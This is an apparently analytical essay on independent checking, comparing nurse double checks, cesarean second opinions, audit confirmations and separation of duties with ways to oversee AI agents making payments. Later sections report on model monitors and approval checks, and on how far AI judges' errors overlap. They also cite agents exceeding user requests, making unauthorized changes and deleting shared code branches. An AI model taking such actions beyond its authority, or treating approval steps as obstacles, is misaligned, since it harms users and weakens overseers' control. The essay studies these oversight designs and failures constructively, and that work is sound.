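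So double-checking seemed to help, yet two-thirds of the pairs who did it still missed the wrong dose. In some pairs, the second nurse talked a less experienced colleague out of a correct concern. Koyama and colleagues also point out a flaw in the comparison. The double-check group gave insulin and the other group gave midazolam, a sedative, and nurses may take more care with insulin whether or not a double check is required.

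Westbrook (2026), in *Outdated, overused and ineffective*, describes a newer trial in which her group had nurses give medicines in simulations, sometimes checking alone and sometimes doing independent double checks with a partner. The 82 nurses found about 66% of the planted errors alone and about 78% in pairs. If the two nurses' misses had been unrelated, both would have missed about 11% of the errors (0.337 × 0.337), and pairs would have found about 89%.

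Some of that shortfall probably came from errors that most nurses find hard to spot. Another cause was social loafing, the tendency to put less effort into a shared task. Westbrook writes that nurses were 10% less likely to detect errors when working in pairs. That figure is for each nurse individually, and the two together still caught more than one nurse alone. But only experienced nurses benefited, with their detection rate rising from 63% alone to about 83% in pairs. Nurses with less than five years' experience found 73% of errors alone and 67% in pairs, a difference that could be due to chance.

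If sharing the work makes each person check carelessly enough, adding a second checker could make the result worse. One person who catches 80% of errors does better than two people who each catch half, because the two together catch only 75% even if their misses are unrelated.

Westbrook wants hospitals to stop requiring double checks and let nurses decide when to ask for one. She cites an American children's intensive care unit that dropped the requirement and saw no increase in errors or deaths, though the unit relied on error reports, which can miss many errors. The nurses in her trial said that independent checks weren't feasible on a busy ward, so a hospital that required them probably wouldn't get the improvement seen in the simulation.

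### How nurses stop checking independently

Sutherland, Phipps and colleagues spent 230 hours observing three children's units in England for *Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety* (2024). All three required independent second checks for most medicines, and two nurses had to sign for each dose. In practice, one nurse would show another the bottle and say what it was and how much she wanted, and the other would say yes or no. Sutherland and colleagues call these checks "performative".

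The nurses had understandable reasons. They were short of time and staff, and they often gave the same drug to the same child for days. One nurse saw no need to repeat the whole process for an unchanged dose, because "it was right on Wednesday, it's still right today." Recalculating the same dose every day does add little evidence if the first calculation was right. But if Wednesday's calculation was wrong, nurses who followed her reasoning would repeat the error each day. They would also miss a syringe that someone had filled incorrectly that morning.

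Some of the rules also seemed arbitrary to the nurses. One required a single check for an asthma inhaler but two for the same inhaler with a plastic spacer attached. A nurse who can't see why a check matters has little reason to do it carefully. One nurse reported that managers had refused to drop the second check for medicines taken by mouth, although it wasn't required by law. The interviews suggested to Sutherland and colleagues that the policy served the hospitals' need for control more than the nurses' concerns.

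Passing a question to someone more senior didn't always bring in new judgment. Under the guidelines, nurses were supposed to refer unclear orders to the prescriber, who was often a junior doctor with less experience of the problem than the nurse. The doctor would then ask the nurse what she wanted done. The hospital could record that a doctor had been consulted, even when the nurse had made the decision.

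Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Nurses' Adherence to Double‐Checking*, reviewed 14 studies and found similar obstacles elsewhere, including interruptions, crowded rooms and the lack of a second nurse. Junior nurses sometimes hesitated to ask senior colleagues for a check, for fear of annoying them or seeming to doubt their skill. In one British children's hospital, nurses double-checked most steps at least 90% of the time but independently checked the dose calculation only 30% of the time. The calculation takes the most thought, and a second person working separately could be most useful there.

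Attempts to improve compliance had mixed results. An American rehabilitation unit gave nurses stickers to sign after checking insulin, and the share of doses with a recorded double check rose from 35% to 72%. A Malaysian intensive care unit for newborns retrained its nurses and introduced a standard procedure, but double-checking of calculations then fell from 79% to 5%, mainly because nurses couldn't find a free colleague or didn't want to interrupt one. A Chinese hospital reported, based on inspections and nursing records, that its staff carried out every required check.

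The stickers and the Chinese records show that a second nurse signed, but not whether that nurse worked anything out. The most convincing success was at an American radiology service, where two-person checks of infusion pumps rose from 0% to 90% of cases and caught four programming errors before they reached a patient. The staff built the check into a pause they already took before each procedure, so nobody had to look for a colleague.

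### Second opinions before cesareans

A required second opinion can change decisions even when it isn't independent. In *Mandatory second opinion to reduce rates of unnecessary caesarean sections*, Althabe, Belizan and colleagues (2004) randomly assigned 36 hospitals in five Latin American countries to continue as usual or to require a second opinion before any non-emergency cesarean. The 34 hospitals that completed the trial handled 149,276 deliveries.

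The policy reduced the cesarean rate by 7.3% relative to the other hospitals (95% interval 0.2% to 14.5%), well short of the 25% the researchers had hoped for. The reduction was larger for operations decided on during labor, at 12.6%, or about 22 fewer operations per 1,000 women in labor. Outcomes for mothers and babies were similar in both groups.

The second doctors were not blinded. London reports in *Hospitals with Second Opinion Policy Perform Fewer Cesarean Sections* that they applied written guidelines and discussed the case with the first doctor, who made the final decision. Hospitals obtained a second opinion for 88% of the operations that required one. The two doctors agreed 96% of the time, and the discussion changed the first doctor's decision in only 2% of cases.

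If changed decisions had been the policy's only effect, the cesarean rate would have fallen by about 2%. The trial's estimate is too imprecise to rule that out, but doctors may also have proposed fewer operations because they knew they would have to defend them to a colleague. That would be the opposite of social loafing. The doctors had to explain their decisions and remained responsible for them, whereas a nurse may assume her partner will catch any mistake.

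Doctors accepted the policy fairly well. Before they knew the results, 54% of those who had worked under it rated it effective or very effective, and 91% would recommend it for public hospitals, but only 65% for private ones. Among women who knew that their doctor had consulted a colleague, 90% said it made them feel better, but this doesn't show that the second doctor had examined the case closely. A later Cochrane review lists guidelines combined with a mandatory second opinion among the few measures with high-quality evidence that they reduce cesareans. Part of the second opinion's success may be due to the guidelines, which gave both doctors an outside standard.

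### Approval rules for agents

Suppose a company requires someone in accounts to approve every payment that an agent makes to a new bank account. The agent writes, "The supplier has changed banks, and the employee has confirmed it. Approve 18,000 to the new account?" The request gives the approver the answer they are supposed to check. An approver who has seen forty genuine requests will expect the next one to be genuine, and may assume that the agent and the employee have already looked into it. The employee may take less care because accounts will check. If the invoice listing the new account is forged, the payment can go out after both people have signed off, although neither has verified the account.

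The company's rule guarantees a second approval, but the approver's judgment is independent only if they look at something other than the request. Zhao and colleagues suggest software in which each nurse enters a calculation separately and the system flags any difference. A payment system could likewise have the requester and the approver each enter the supplier's account number. The approver then couldn't just click "Yes" without opening the company's file, though they could still copy the number from the forged email if they had it.

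ISMP advises hospitals to use barcode scanners instead of people where scanners are more reliable. If the agent can read the supplier file, it can compare the account numbers itself and ask the approver only about what the file can't show, such as whether anyone has called the supplier on a known number. The company would probably also need to limit such requests to large or unusual payments. If every small invoice required the same procedure, employees would probably find shortcuts, as the nurses did.

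A high approval rate doesn't by itself show that approvers have stopped paying attention. If 95% of requests are right, a perfect checker would approve 95% of them. The company needs to know how many wrong requests get through, which it can't learn from its approval log. It could find out by occasionally sending approvers harmless test requests with planted errors, as the researchers did with the nurses, and counting how many they catch.

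## Who besides the user could an agent ask?

A second approver who reads only the email the user read adds little, so an agent that doubts the forged invoice needs another source. It could consult the employee's manager, the supplier, a fraud specialist, or a record such as last year's contract. How much each source helps depends on whether it relies on the same information as the user. For a person, it also depends on how well they know what the user wants, whether they want the same outcome, and whether they have the authority to decide.

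### Candidates for the invoice

The manager is the obvious person to ask because they can refuse the payment. They may also know which project the invoice belongs to, and so guess better than an outsider whether the employee meant March or April. But the manager may know nothing about the new bank account beyond what the forwarded email says. They can also share the employee's interests, for example if the department has to spend its budget before the end of the year. The manager is therefore most useful for deciding whether the employee may send 18,000 to an account the company has never paid.

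A co-owner, such as a business partner or a spouse with a joint account, has authority because the money is partly theirs. The agent may need their consent even when it has no doubts about the payment, but that consent may not show that the payment is safe. In the Barclays case, the criminal had also convinced Fiona Philipp's husband, so if the bank had called him as well, he would probably have sincerely confirmed the payment.

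The real supplier is the party most affected, and it knows first-hand whether it has changed banks. It has no reason to lie, since a false answer would send its own money elsewhere. The supplier is a less reliable source on the amount. If the company disputes whether it owes 12,000 or 18,000, the supplier gains by saying 18,000. So an agent has to consider a third party's interests separately for each question. The supplier also can't authorize the company to pay, though it can choose which account receives the money.

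A subject expert, such as an accountant or fraud specialist, will recognize a sudden change of bank details as a common sign of fraud, which the employee may not know. But an expert who sees only the forwarded email is judging the same evidence, and even with more skill may still be fooled by a good forgery. The expert's best advice may be to phone the supplier. Experts usually can't say which invoice the employee meant, and they rarely have authority over the payment.

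Records held by someone else are useful because the employee's beliefs can't change them. For example, many banks now ask the recipient's bank whether the name on the account matches the one the payer entered. This check would expose a thief who gave the supplier's name but his own account number. However, it can miss a thief who registers a company with a similar name, and it can flag an honest supplier that uses its parent company's account.

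To check whether a new invoice is forged, the agent should call the supplier at the number in an old contract, if an old contract lists it. If the invoice is forged, the number on it would probably reach the forger.

The company's own records are less safe. If someone has already copied the new account number from the forged email into the supplier file, the file will match the invoice. An audit by the City of College Station, Texas, found that some employees could both change suppliers' bank details and approve those changes. An agent that consults such a file should check when the entry last changed and who changed it.

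| | Knows what the employee wants | Relies on the forged email | Shares the employee's interests | Can authorize the payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employee (the user) | Best source | Yes | – | Up to a spending limit |
| Manager | Partly | Often | Partly | Yes, up to a higher limit |
| Co-owner | Partly | Often | Mostly | Yes, for shared money |
| Real supplier | Very little | No | On the account, but perhaps not the amount | No |
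| Accountant or fraud specialist | Very little | If they see nothing else | Usually not | Rarely |
| Contract, known phone number or account-name check | Past agreements at most | No, unless someone has updated the record from the email | Has none | No |

The entries assume an honest employee. If the employee is the thief, the supplier is an even better person to ask, because the supplier's interests are directly opposed to the employee's. Another AI model could compare the documents, and in serious cases an agent might consider the police, a regulator or the user's family, but those options have their own problems.

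### The cost of distance

In general, the more contact someone has with the user, the more they learn about what the user wants and the more of the user's errors they pick up. A colleague who sits near the employee and reads the same emails may know that the employee meant the April invoice, but may also believe the forged email about the supplier moving banks. A clerk at the supplier's office won't believe that email but has no idea which invoice the employee meant.

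Distant checkers also object to actions that make sense to people who know the reasons. Suppose the employee wants to pay three weeks early because the supplier is short of cash and the company depends on its parts. An outside accountant may report the early payment as a mistake, whereas a manager who knew about the cash shortage would allow it.

Compromising by asking someone in the middle, such as the manager, can fail. Suppose that of 50 wrong payments, 25 are wrong because the agent picked the wrong invoice and 25 because the bank account belongs to a thief.

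| Person asked | Wrong invoices caught | False accounts caught | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employee | 24 | 2 | 26 |
| Manager | 12 | 10 | 22 |
| Supplier, on a known number | 0 | 24 | 24 |

The manager knows something about both subjects but catches the fewest errors. If the agent asks the employee which invoice to pay and the supplier which account to use, it catches at least 48 of the 50. A manager with better information could do better. But when an agent can separate what the user wants from what is true, it can usually put each question to whoever knows most about it, so it doesn't need one person who is fairly good at both.

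Some decisions depend on both a fact the user doesn't know and a judgment the outside source can't make. Whether to pay today despite a small chance of fraud depends on how likely the fraud is, which the employee doesn't know, and on how much a delay matters, which the supplier can't judge for the company. The agent can ask the supplier first and take the answer back to the user: "The supplier says it hasn't changed banks. What would you like to do?" The employee still decides, but with a fact that didn't come from the email.

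The trade-off also has exceptions. If an assistant took notes at the meeting where the employee chose the April invoice but never saw the email, the assistant knows the employee's wishes without sharing the false belief. Nobody seems to have measured how quickly knowledge of a user's intent declines the further someone is from the user, so an agent would do better to ask what a person has seen than to infer it from their job title.

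### Separation of duties

Accountants have long refused to treat the person who requests a payment as a check on it. Under the principle of separation of duties, also called segregation of duties, a company divides a transaction among several people so that nobody controls all of it. In *Standards for Internal Control in the Federal Government* (2025), the US Government Accountability Office tells federal managers to consider assigning approval of a transaction, custody of the money or goods, and the accounting to different people. The Texas Comptroller, who oversees the state's payments, similarly wants no single person to be able to enter or alter a payment and then release it.

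If an employee asks an agent to make a payment and forwards it an email with the account number, the agent may copy that number into the payment and send it back to the employee for approval. The employee is then approving their own request, even though two parties seem to have taken part. Under separation of duties, the company would still need someone else to approve the payment.

GitHub, a site where programmers store and review code, already applies this principle to an agent. Its Copilot agent can write code on request and propose adding it to a project, but many projects require a certain number of people to approve a change first. According to GitHub's *Review output from Copilot*, approval from the person who asked Copilot for the work doesn't count toward that number. Microsoft's *Assigning, tracking, and troubleshooting Copilot coding agent tasks* explains that this ensures an independent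 review. The requester should still read the code, since they know best whether it does what they wanted. Since September 2026, project administrators can also let Copilot's own reviews count as approvals, although GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) notes that this setting is off by default.

GAO acknowledges that separating duties can't absolutely prevent fraud, because the people involved may collude. A US security standard reproduced in myctrl.tools' *Dual Authorization* suggests changing who gives the second approval from time to time, so that a dishonest employee can't rely on the same partner. It also advises organizations to consider the risk of requiring two approvals where safety depends on an immediate response.

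A small business may have nobody to act as the second person. GAO tells managers in that position to design alternative controls. A call to the supplier's known number is probably the most practical control for an owner who works alone, because it requires no extra staff and reaches someone better informed than a colleague would be.

### How auditors ask

An auditor checking a company's accounts faces much the same problem as the agent. The managers prepared the accounts and know more about them than any outsider, but if the auditor asked only the managers whether the accounts were right, they would repeat their own errors or lies. Auditors therefore often write to outsiders, for example to ask the company's bank how much money the company has on deposit.

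The international standard for these requests is ISA 505. New Zealand's version, the External Reporting Board's *External Confirmations* (2011), requires the auditor to control the whole exchange. The auditor chooses what to ask, picks someone who knows the answer, checks the address, and has the reply sent directly back. If the managers handled any of these steps, they could send the request to a friend or change the reply. An agent should likewise find the supplier's number itself, in a record that predates the email, rather than ask the employee for it.

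The wording of the question also matters, because an outsider may confirm a figure without looking it up. Auditors can instead leave the figure out and ask the outsider to supply it. For the invoice, the agent would ask the supplier "Which account should we pay?" without reading out the new number. However, fewer people reply to blank requests, because answering them takes more work.

In a negative confirmation, an auditor asks an outsider to reply only if something is wrong. Auditors regard this as weaker evidence, and may rely on it alone only under strict conditions, including a low risk of error and many small, similar items. An agent that writes "I'll pay this at five o'clock unless you object" is asking for a negative confirmation. Silence may mean that nobody read the message, so this is a poor way to check a large payment to a new account.

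An emailed reply can also be fake, so the auditor may phone the sender to confirm they wrote it. If the company's managers refuse to let the auditor contact someone, the auditor has to ask why, look for evidence that the reason is valid, and consider whether the refusal suggests fraud. The reason may be innocent, such as a legal dispute with the other party. An employee who tells the agent not to call the supplier may also have an innocent reason, but the agent should ask what it is.

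According to ICAEW's *External confirmations in an ISA audit*, ISA 505 doesn't specify when auditors must use outside confirmations. Other standards require auditors to consider them and to seek more persuasive evidence where the risk is higher. Auditors still depend partly on the company for these confirmations, since some outsiders will reply only if its managers have authorized them to.

### What auditors still ask managers

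Auditors also collect written statements from the managers and directors they are checking, under a separate standard, ISA 580. Under the New Zealand version, the External Reporting Board's *Written Representations* (2011), these statements are necessary evidence but never enough on their own for any of the matters they cover. Even a reliable statement doesn't reduce the other evidence an auditor has to collect. If the directors won't confirm that they have met their responsibilities for the accounts, the auditor has to decline to give an opinion.

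The standard's treatment of intent is especially relevant to agents. The right value for an investment in the accounts can depend on whether the company plans to keep or sell it. No bank or customer can confirm the company's plan, so the auditor may be unable to reach a conclusion without a written statement from the managers. The auditor can also consider whether the managers have carried out their stated plans in the past, what reasons they give for this one, whether the company is able to follow it, and whether anything else contradicts it.

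An agent could do the same with an employee who says "I want to pay the April invoice early". It could notice that the employee has always paid this supplier late, or that the account doesn't hold enough money. Neither fact would prove that the employee wants something else, but the agent would have a reason to ask again and mention the discrepancy.

The comparison with auditing has a limit. An auditor works for people outside management and wants to know what managers intend because the accounts must be accurate. An agent works for the user and usually has to act on the user's wishes, so it should need much stronger grounds than an auditor to doubt a plain statement of what the user wants. But it can be as skeptical as an auditor about factual claims, such as whether the supplier has changed banks.

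### Two people for a biometric match

Some AI systems identify people remotely, for instance from camera images of their faces. Article 14 of the EU AI Act will soon prohibit organizations from acting on a match from such a system unless at least two competent people have separately verified it. EU or national lawmakers can waive this requirement for police, migration, border control and asylum work if they consider it disproportionate.

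The rule was due to apply from August 2026, but the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed it to 2 December 2027. Systems already on the market by then are covered only if their design later changes significantly, but those meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

This is a weaker precedent than GitHub's rule. An introductory passage of the Act, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, allows the person operating the system to be one of the two verifiers. The law prevents one person from acting alone but still counts the operator as a check. It doesn't expressly require the second person to be unaware of the first one's conclusion, and the same blurred photograph could mislead them both.

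### When several people have authority

A third party may supply authority as well as information. Some tasks have several principals, meaning people whose authority the agent needs in order to act. *SARC* (Besanson, 2026), a proposed design for controlling AI agents, describes two ways to combine their authority. Under an "all-of" rule, every relevant principal has to agree, as when a purchase requires the requester's authorization, the manager's approval and finance's release of funds. Under an "any-of" rule, one qualified person is enough, as when any senior doctor can authorize an emergency exception.

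The choice of rule makes a large difference. The table applies both rules to the earlier invented example of 1,000 payment requests, assuming that the user and the more independent checker err independently.

| Rule | Right requests paid | Wrong requests paid |
|---|---|---|
| User alone | 931 | 45 |
| Both must agree | 838 | 9 |
| Either is enough | 948 | 46 |

If approval from either the user or the checker is enough, the checker provides no protection, because the user can approve a wrong payment that the checker has refused. Requiring both approvals blocks most of the wrong payments, but it also blocks 112 of the 950 right ones.

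Besanson makes all-of the default, meaning everyone must approve, and requires designers to state explicitly when one person's approval is enough. This seems right for payments to new accounts, which are hard to reverse. But it also gives each person a veto. If two business partners disagree about paying a supplier, the one who objects can block the payment, and the company may owe a late fee. Besanson's design brings such conflicts to people's attention but doesn't resolve them. For a step that prevents harm and is easy to undo, such as holding a suspicious payment for an hour, a company could reasonably let any one approver decide.

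Besanson also proposes that authority should only narrow as one party delegates to another. If the employee may spend 10,000 and the agent's bank login allows 100,000, the agent may spend only 10,000 on the employee's behalf. A user therefore can't gain authority by asking a more powerful agent to act. The proposal has so far been tested only in simulation, which can show that software enforces the rules but not how well they would work in a real company.

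Even requiring every approver to agree doesn't guarantee an independent check, since they may all have read the same forged email. Someone still has to call the supplier, although the supplier has no vote on whether the company pays.

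## Is a second AI model an independent checker?

An agent could put its question to a second AI model before bothering a manager or phoning a supplier, which would be quick and cheap. *Blind to the Pivotal Vote* (Shu, 2026) timed a model's verdict on a short program at 5.7 seconds, whereas the second nurse in the Sydney hospital study spent 6.4 minutes on each check. *SynthAVE* (Scarinci, Negri and colleagues, 2026) reports paying $290.50 for 267,246 verdicts on product descriptions, about a tenth of a cent each. Checking a long email thread would cost more, but still far less than a colleague's time.

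Using a second model also means that no colleague has to read about the user's affairs. This privacy advantage is smaller if another company runs the model. Bhatia and Neuman (2026) argue in *Protecting the System, Stranding the User* that an outside agent can't properly judge what a user wants without the underlying conversation, and that sending it would leak one company's private logs to another.

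### Models that approve actions

Several companies use a second model for checks that users once did. In Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, a separate agent can decide whether the main one may act outside its restricted workspace. OpenAI separates the two because the main agent is built to finish the task and may treat an approval step as an obstacle. If the reviewing agent refuses, the main agent has to find a safer method or ask the user.

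Anthropic's automated check in Claude Code also falls back on the user after it blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session. The past incidents Anthropic gives as background include one in which an agent misread an instruction and deleted branches (separate lines of work) from a shared code store. A second reader might well catch an error like that.

Some of these checkers are blinded, in the sense used for second medical opinions. In Google's Chrome browser, a separate model vets the agent's actions. SecurityWeek quotes Google as saying that this model sees only a summary of the proposed action and no web content, so a malicious page can't mislead it directly. *Intent Contracts* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the check in Claude Code sees the user's messages and the proposed action, but not the agent's explanations or the output of its tools.

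The agent's explanation could bias the second model, which is a good reason to hide it. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which an earlier score pulled a model's judgment toward it even when the prompt said to disregard the score. A first diagnosis influenced the dermatopathologists in much the same way. But two models that never see each other's answers can still make the same mistake.

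### How much models' errors overlap

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven companies whether the second sentence in each of 1,000 pairs followed from the first, contradicted it, or did neither. The answer chosen by most of 100 human readers counted as correct. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so by the formula for the effective number of sources, the nine were worth about 2.2 independent models.

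All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items. If their errors had been unrelated, that would have happened less than once. The majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model.

Some of these sentence pairs are ambiguous, so a "wrong" answer may be one that fewer people preferred. Ambiguity can't fully explain the models' shared errors, because on the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine models were still worth only about 2.7 independent models. Kohli estimates that ten human readers were worth 4.0 to 5.8 independent readers across three sets of items. This suggests that people's errors overlap less than models' do, though the comparison favors people because the same readers' votes defined the right answers.

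In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) made ten judges from five small models, each with two different prompts, and had them pick the better of two answers to a question. Scarinci and colleagues used seven models with three prompts each, making 21 configurations, to check whether a product's description supported a claim such as "color: silver". Shu asked seven models whether programs were correct without letting them run the code.

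| Study | Judges | Average error correlation | Equivalent independent judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| Hossain and colleagues | 10 | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| Scarinci and colleagues | 21 | 0.36 | 2.6 |
| Shu | 7 | 0.28 | 2.6 |

The last column measures overlap and doesn't predict how often a majority will be right. Together, the 21 configurations reached 95.0% accuracy, about three points higher than the best one alone, while Kohli's panel gained almost nothing over its best member.

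The studies also found different error rates for unanimous panels. When Kohli's nine models all gave the same answer, it was wrong 9.1% of the time. In the product study, an expert reviewed 100 unanimous verdicts and corrected none of them. But product descriptions usually settle the question more clearly than Kohli's sentence pairs, and the expert reviewed only verdicts that also matched the label assigned when the description was generated. None of these studies included deliberate deception, such as an email forged to make the wrong answer look right, so the product study may be a poor guide to a case involving an invoice and a bank account, even if that case seems closer to its task.

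### Does a model from another company help?

One remedy is to choose a checker from a different model family, where a family is a group of models that share a developer or a common base. The studies seem to disagree about whether this works. In the product study, the error correlation was 0.53 within families and 0.34 between them. Kohli found a gap of only 0.05 on the sentence task, and the three most correlated pairs each combined models from different companies, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro the highest at 0.60. Hossain and colleagues found that judges from the same family shared fewer errors on one set of questions (by 0.08) and more on another (by 0.19).

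The studies disagree partly because they compared different things. In the product study, two judges from one family were the same model with different prompts. Kohli compared different models from one company, such as GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. The small-model study also paired each model with itself under two prompts, but one prompt asked for a direct comparison of the answers and the other for a separate score for each. Some models had opposite biases under the two prompts, which could make one model look like two fairly independent judges.

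Rewording a question and asking the same model again therefore seems a poor way to get a second opinion. In the product study, three models with one prompt each were right 91.8% of the time on average, compared with 89.9% for one model with three prompts. Rewording Kohli's prompt for all nine models left the result at about 2.2, and telling them to reason step by step lowered it to 1.9. Changing the random training seed didn't help much either. In the small-model study, two judges that differed only in their seed had error correlations of 0.36 to 0.39, and the second added only 0.11 of an independent judge to the panel.

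Using a checker from another company may help less than those results suggest. Hossain and colleagues also tested GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, which each chose the better answer 91 to 93% of the time. When one was wrong, another was wrong in 64% of cases, nearly eight times the rate expected by chance. The three were equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges. Pavlíček and colleagues tried an auditor from another model family in a fact-checking system where every model read the same evidence. The system's findings became neither more accurate nor more independent of a single model's verdict.

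*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors between two types of AI judge, which suggests that the problem extends beyond conventional language models. The paper lists shared training and overly literal reading among the possible causes, but its data can't separate them.

Mixing strong and weak models increased independence more. The leading models' errors had a correlation of only 0.07 with the small models' errors, and adding five small models to six leading ones made the panel equivalent to 3.8 independent judges, up from 1.9. But the larger panel's majority was right 91.5% of the time, while GPT-5.6, Claude and Grok on their own were right 93.3% of the time. A weak model makes different errors partly because it makes more of them, so a company shouldn't choose a checker for its independence alone.

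### Close votes

An average correlation can also hide where a different kind of check helps. Shu had seven models judge 3,241 programs, then replaced one randomly chosen vote with the result of running about a fifth of the program's tests. Accuracy rose from 82.4% to 84.3%, even though the panel's effective number of votes barely changed, from 2.61 to 2.57.

The entire gain came from the 16.2% of programs on which the models had split 4–3, where accuracy rose by 11.2 percentage points. Accuracy couldn't rise on the other programs, because changing one vote can't reverse a 5–2 majority. A company that looked only at the average correlation would have missed a large benefit in the close cases.

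Shu suggests running an expensive check only when the vote is that close, since the result can't otherwise change the majority. This saves money if the check counts as one vote among seven. It would be a poor rule for the forged invoice, where one call to the supplier should outweigh any number of models that have read the email. Even in Shu's data, 370 of the panel's 569 errors had majorities of at least 5–2. A convincing forgery might well fool all seven models, and the agent would then never call the supplier.

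The tests alone were right 87.6% of the time, better than any version of the panel. They had an advantage because they came from the full set of tests that defined a correct program. But running a program also produces evidence that reading it does not, and a test took a twentieth of a second.

### The agent's errors and the user's errors

These panels judged sentences, answers, products and programs, for which the researchers had an answer key. The studies did not measure how well a second model can tell what a user wants. Wang and colleagues came closer by testing whether a second model could keep an agent within its user's request. GPT-6.1 Terra was the agent, and a smaller model, GLM-5.3 Flash, checked its actions.

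In one experiment, the researchers secretly added a harmless extra request to the agent's copy of the user's message, to imitate an agent that takes on more than it was asked to do. The second model saw the original message. Across 30 runs, none of the extra work went ahead. Ordinary code was partly responsible, because the agent had to quote the user's words and the code rejected any quotation that wasn't in the original message.

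The reviewer could only accept or refuse a whole command, so the agent finished the requested work in just 16 of the 30 runs. When the second model instead wrote each command from the agent's description, it could leave out the extra part, and the number rose to 27.

The second model did worse with vague requests. Wang and colleagues used 96 instructions to cancel computing jobs, restart services or delete stored files. Some of the instructions identified their targets only loosely, such as "my stale jobs for ticket range 48xx". They added a sentence explaining which system the user meant, but not which jobs or files the request covered.

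| Arrangement | Completed safely | Made an unauthorized change | Share of runs with any change that included an unauthorized one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent alone | 21 of 96 | 14 of 96 | 40% |
| Reviewer sees the command | 32 of 96 | 25 of 96 | 43% |
| Reviewer also sees the agent's stated goal | 19 of 96 | 18 of 96 | 49% |
| Second model writes the command | 35 of 96 | 29 of 96 | 45% |

No arrangement with a second model had fewer unauthorized changes than the agent alone. In two of them the agent acted much more often, which accounts for most of the increase. Perhaps the agent took less care when another model would check its work, as some nurses seem to, but the experiment can't show that. Without the added sentence, however, the reviewer that saw the agent's goal cut unauthorized changes from 15 to 2, but it also left more tasks unfinished, 87 compared with 77.

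Every unauthorized change in the table came from a request that covered a range of tickets. The second model could read the user's words but couldn't check the system to see who owned the jobs. Telling it to decline when unsure made no difference, because an agent that named specific jobs and quoted a real request gave it no reason to doubt. The study tested only one pair of models, and a checker with access to the job records might have done better.

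The same limit applies to the user's own errors. Suppose the employee writes "Pay the supplier's new account" and the agent proposes to pay that account. A checker that sees only the instruction and the proposed payment will find that they match. Hiding the forged email from this checker prevents the forger from misleading it directly, but also hides any clue to the forgery. If the checker reads the email, it may notice a misspelled address that the agent and the employee missed, but without other information, neither it nor an accountant could know where the supplier banks.

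The conversation also doesn't show whether the employee is the thief or, unless it includes the company's rules, whether the employee may spend 18,000. Giving the second model the company's spending limits and past payments would help, but mainly because of the records, which the first agent could have checked too.

A second model may also answer when it has no basis for an answer. When Pavlíček and colleagues removed the relevant evidence from their fact-checking task, models still reached a verdict on 7 to 14% of the claims, though they may have known some of the answers from training. A company should therefore let a checker reply "I can't tell from this" and have the agent treat that reply as a reason to look elsewhere.

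Bhatia and Neuman argue that any check on intent can only estimate it. A system can confirm afterwards that a payment stayed under a limit, but nobody can inspect what the user had in mind, and a user who doesn't complain may simply have put up with the result. They want systems to report a pass or fail for the rules and, separately, an estimate of whether the intent was met that is openly labeled as uncertain. The user's own answer is still much better evidence of intent than estimates from any number of models.

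A second model could still help the agent decide whether to ask, since its independent reading could expose an ambiguous request. But agreement between the two models wouldn't show that "pay the supplier's latest invoice" was clear. Both could take "latest" to mean the invoice with the most recent date when the employee meant the one that arrived this morning.

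## What does it cost to ask someone else?

A call to the supplier could expose the forged invoice. But most invoices are genuine, and calling about those takes staff time and may lead to a late fee. Delay, false alarms and reviewers' time are fairly easy to count, but it is harder to measure what users lose when an agent discusses their affairs with someone else, or what they do about it afterwards.

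### Treatment delayed by a safety check

In 2010 Brian Strom of the University of Pennsylvania and colleagues published a randomized trial of a hospital alert that doctors couldn't simply click away. The alert covered the blood thinner warfarin and the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, which together raise the risk of bleeding.

According to HealthExec's *AIM Feature*, the alert blocked the order if a clinician ordered one drug for a patient already taking the other, or ordered both at once. The clinician could get past the block only by phoning the pharmacist or by entering the one exempt reason for the antibiotic, which was to prevent a particular kind of pneumonia.

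The researchers randomly assigned 1,981 clinicians at two Philadelphia hospitals to this "nearly hard stop" or to the hospitals' usual practice, in which a pharmacist called the prescriber about the risk. They counted an alert as successful if the clinician didn't reorder the drug within ten minutes. Penn Medicine reports success rates of 57.2% with the new alert and 13.5% with the usual practice.

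The university's ethics board stopped the trial after about six months because four patients in the new alert's group had waited too long for a drug they needed, two for the antibiotic and two for warfarin. According to International Business Times' *Automatic drug safety system can delay treatment*, the delays lasted up to three days, probably because clinicians got distracted and never made the call. None of the four came to harm, but David Bates argued in an accompanying editorial that going without the best antibiotic was riskier for such patients than the drug combination.

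The same board had at first objected to the trial for the opposite reason. It thought the alert would so obviously help that withholding it from half the clinicians would be unethical.

Four cases are too few to show how often such an alert delays treatment. The 57.2% figure may also overstate the benefit, because the trial counted it as a success when a clinician gave up on a drug that the patient needed. But the trial shows that a check can work as intended and still hurt the people whose requests were right.

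An agent that holds a payment until the supplier replies could cause the same kind of delay. Unlike a busy doctor, it won't forget to make the call, but the supplier's clerk may forget to call back, so the agent has to follow up with the supplier and tell the employee that the payment is waiting. A three-day delay may cost the company a small late fee, or it may stop a delivery that its factory needs.

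### Warnings that people can dismiss

Warning people and letting them carry on is easier, but prescribers override most such warnings. *Override rate of drug-drug interaction alerts in clinical decision support systems* (2024) pooled 16 studies and found that physicians overrode 90% of alerts about drug interactions (95% interval 85% to 95%). O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed (2025), in *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance*, put the figure at 79.8%, with individual studies ranging from 55.4% to 95.7%. In Strom's comparison group, clinicians went ahead after 86.5% of alerts.

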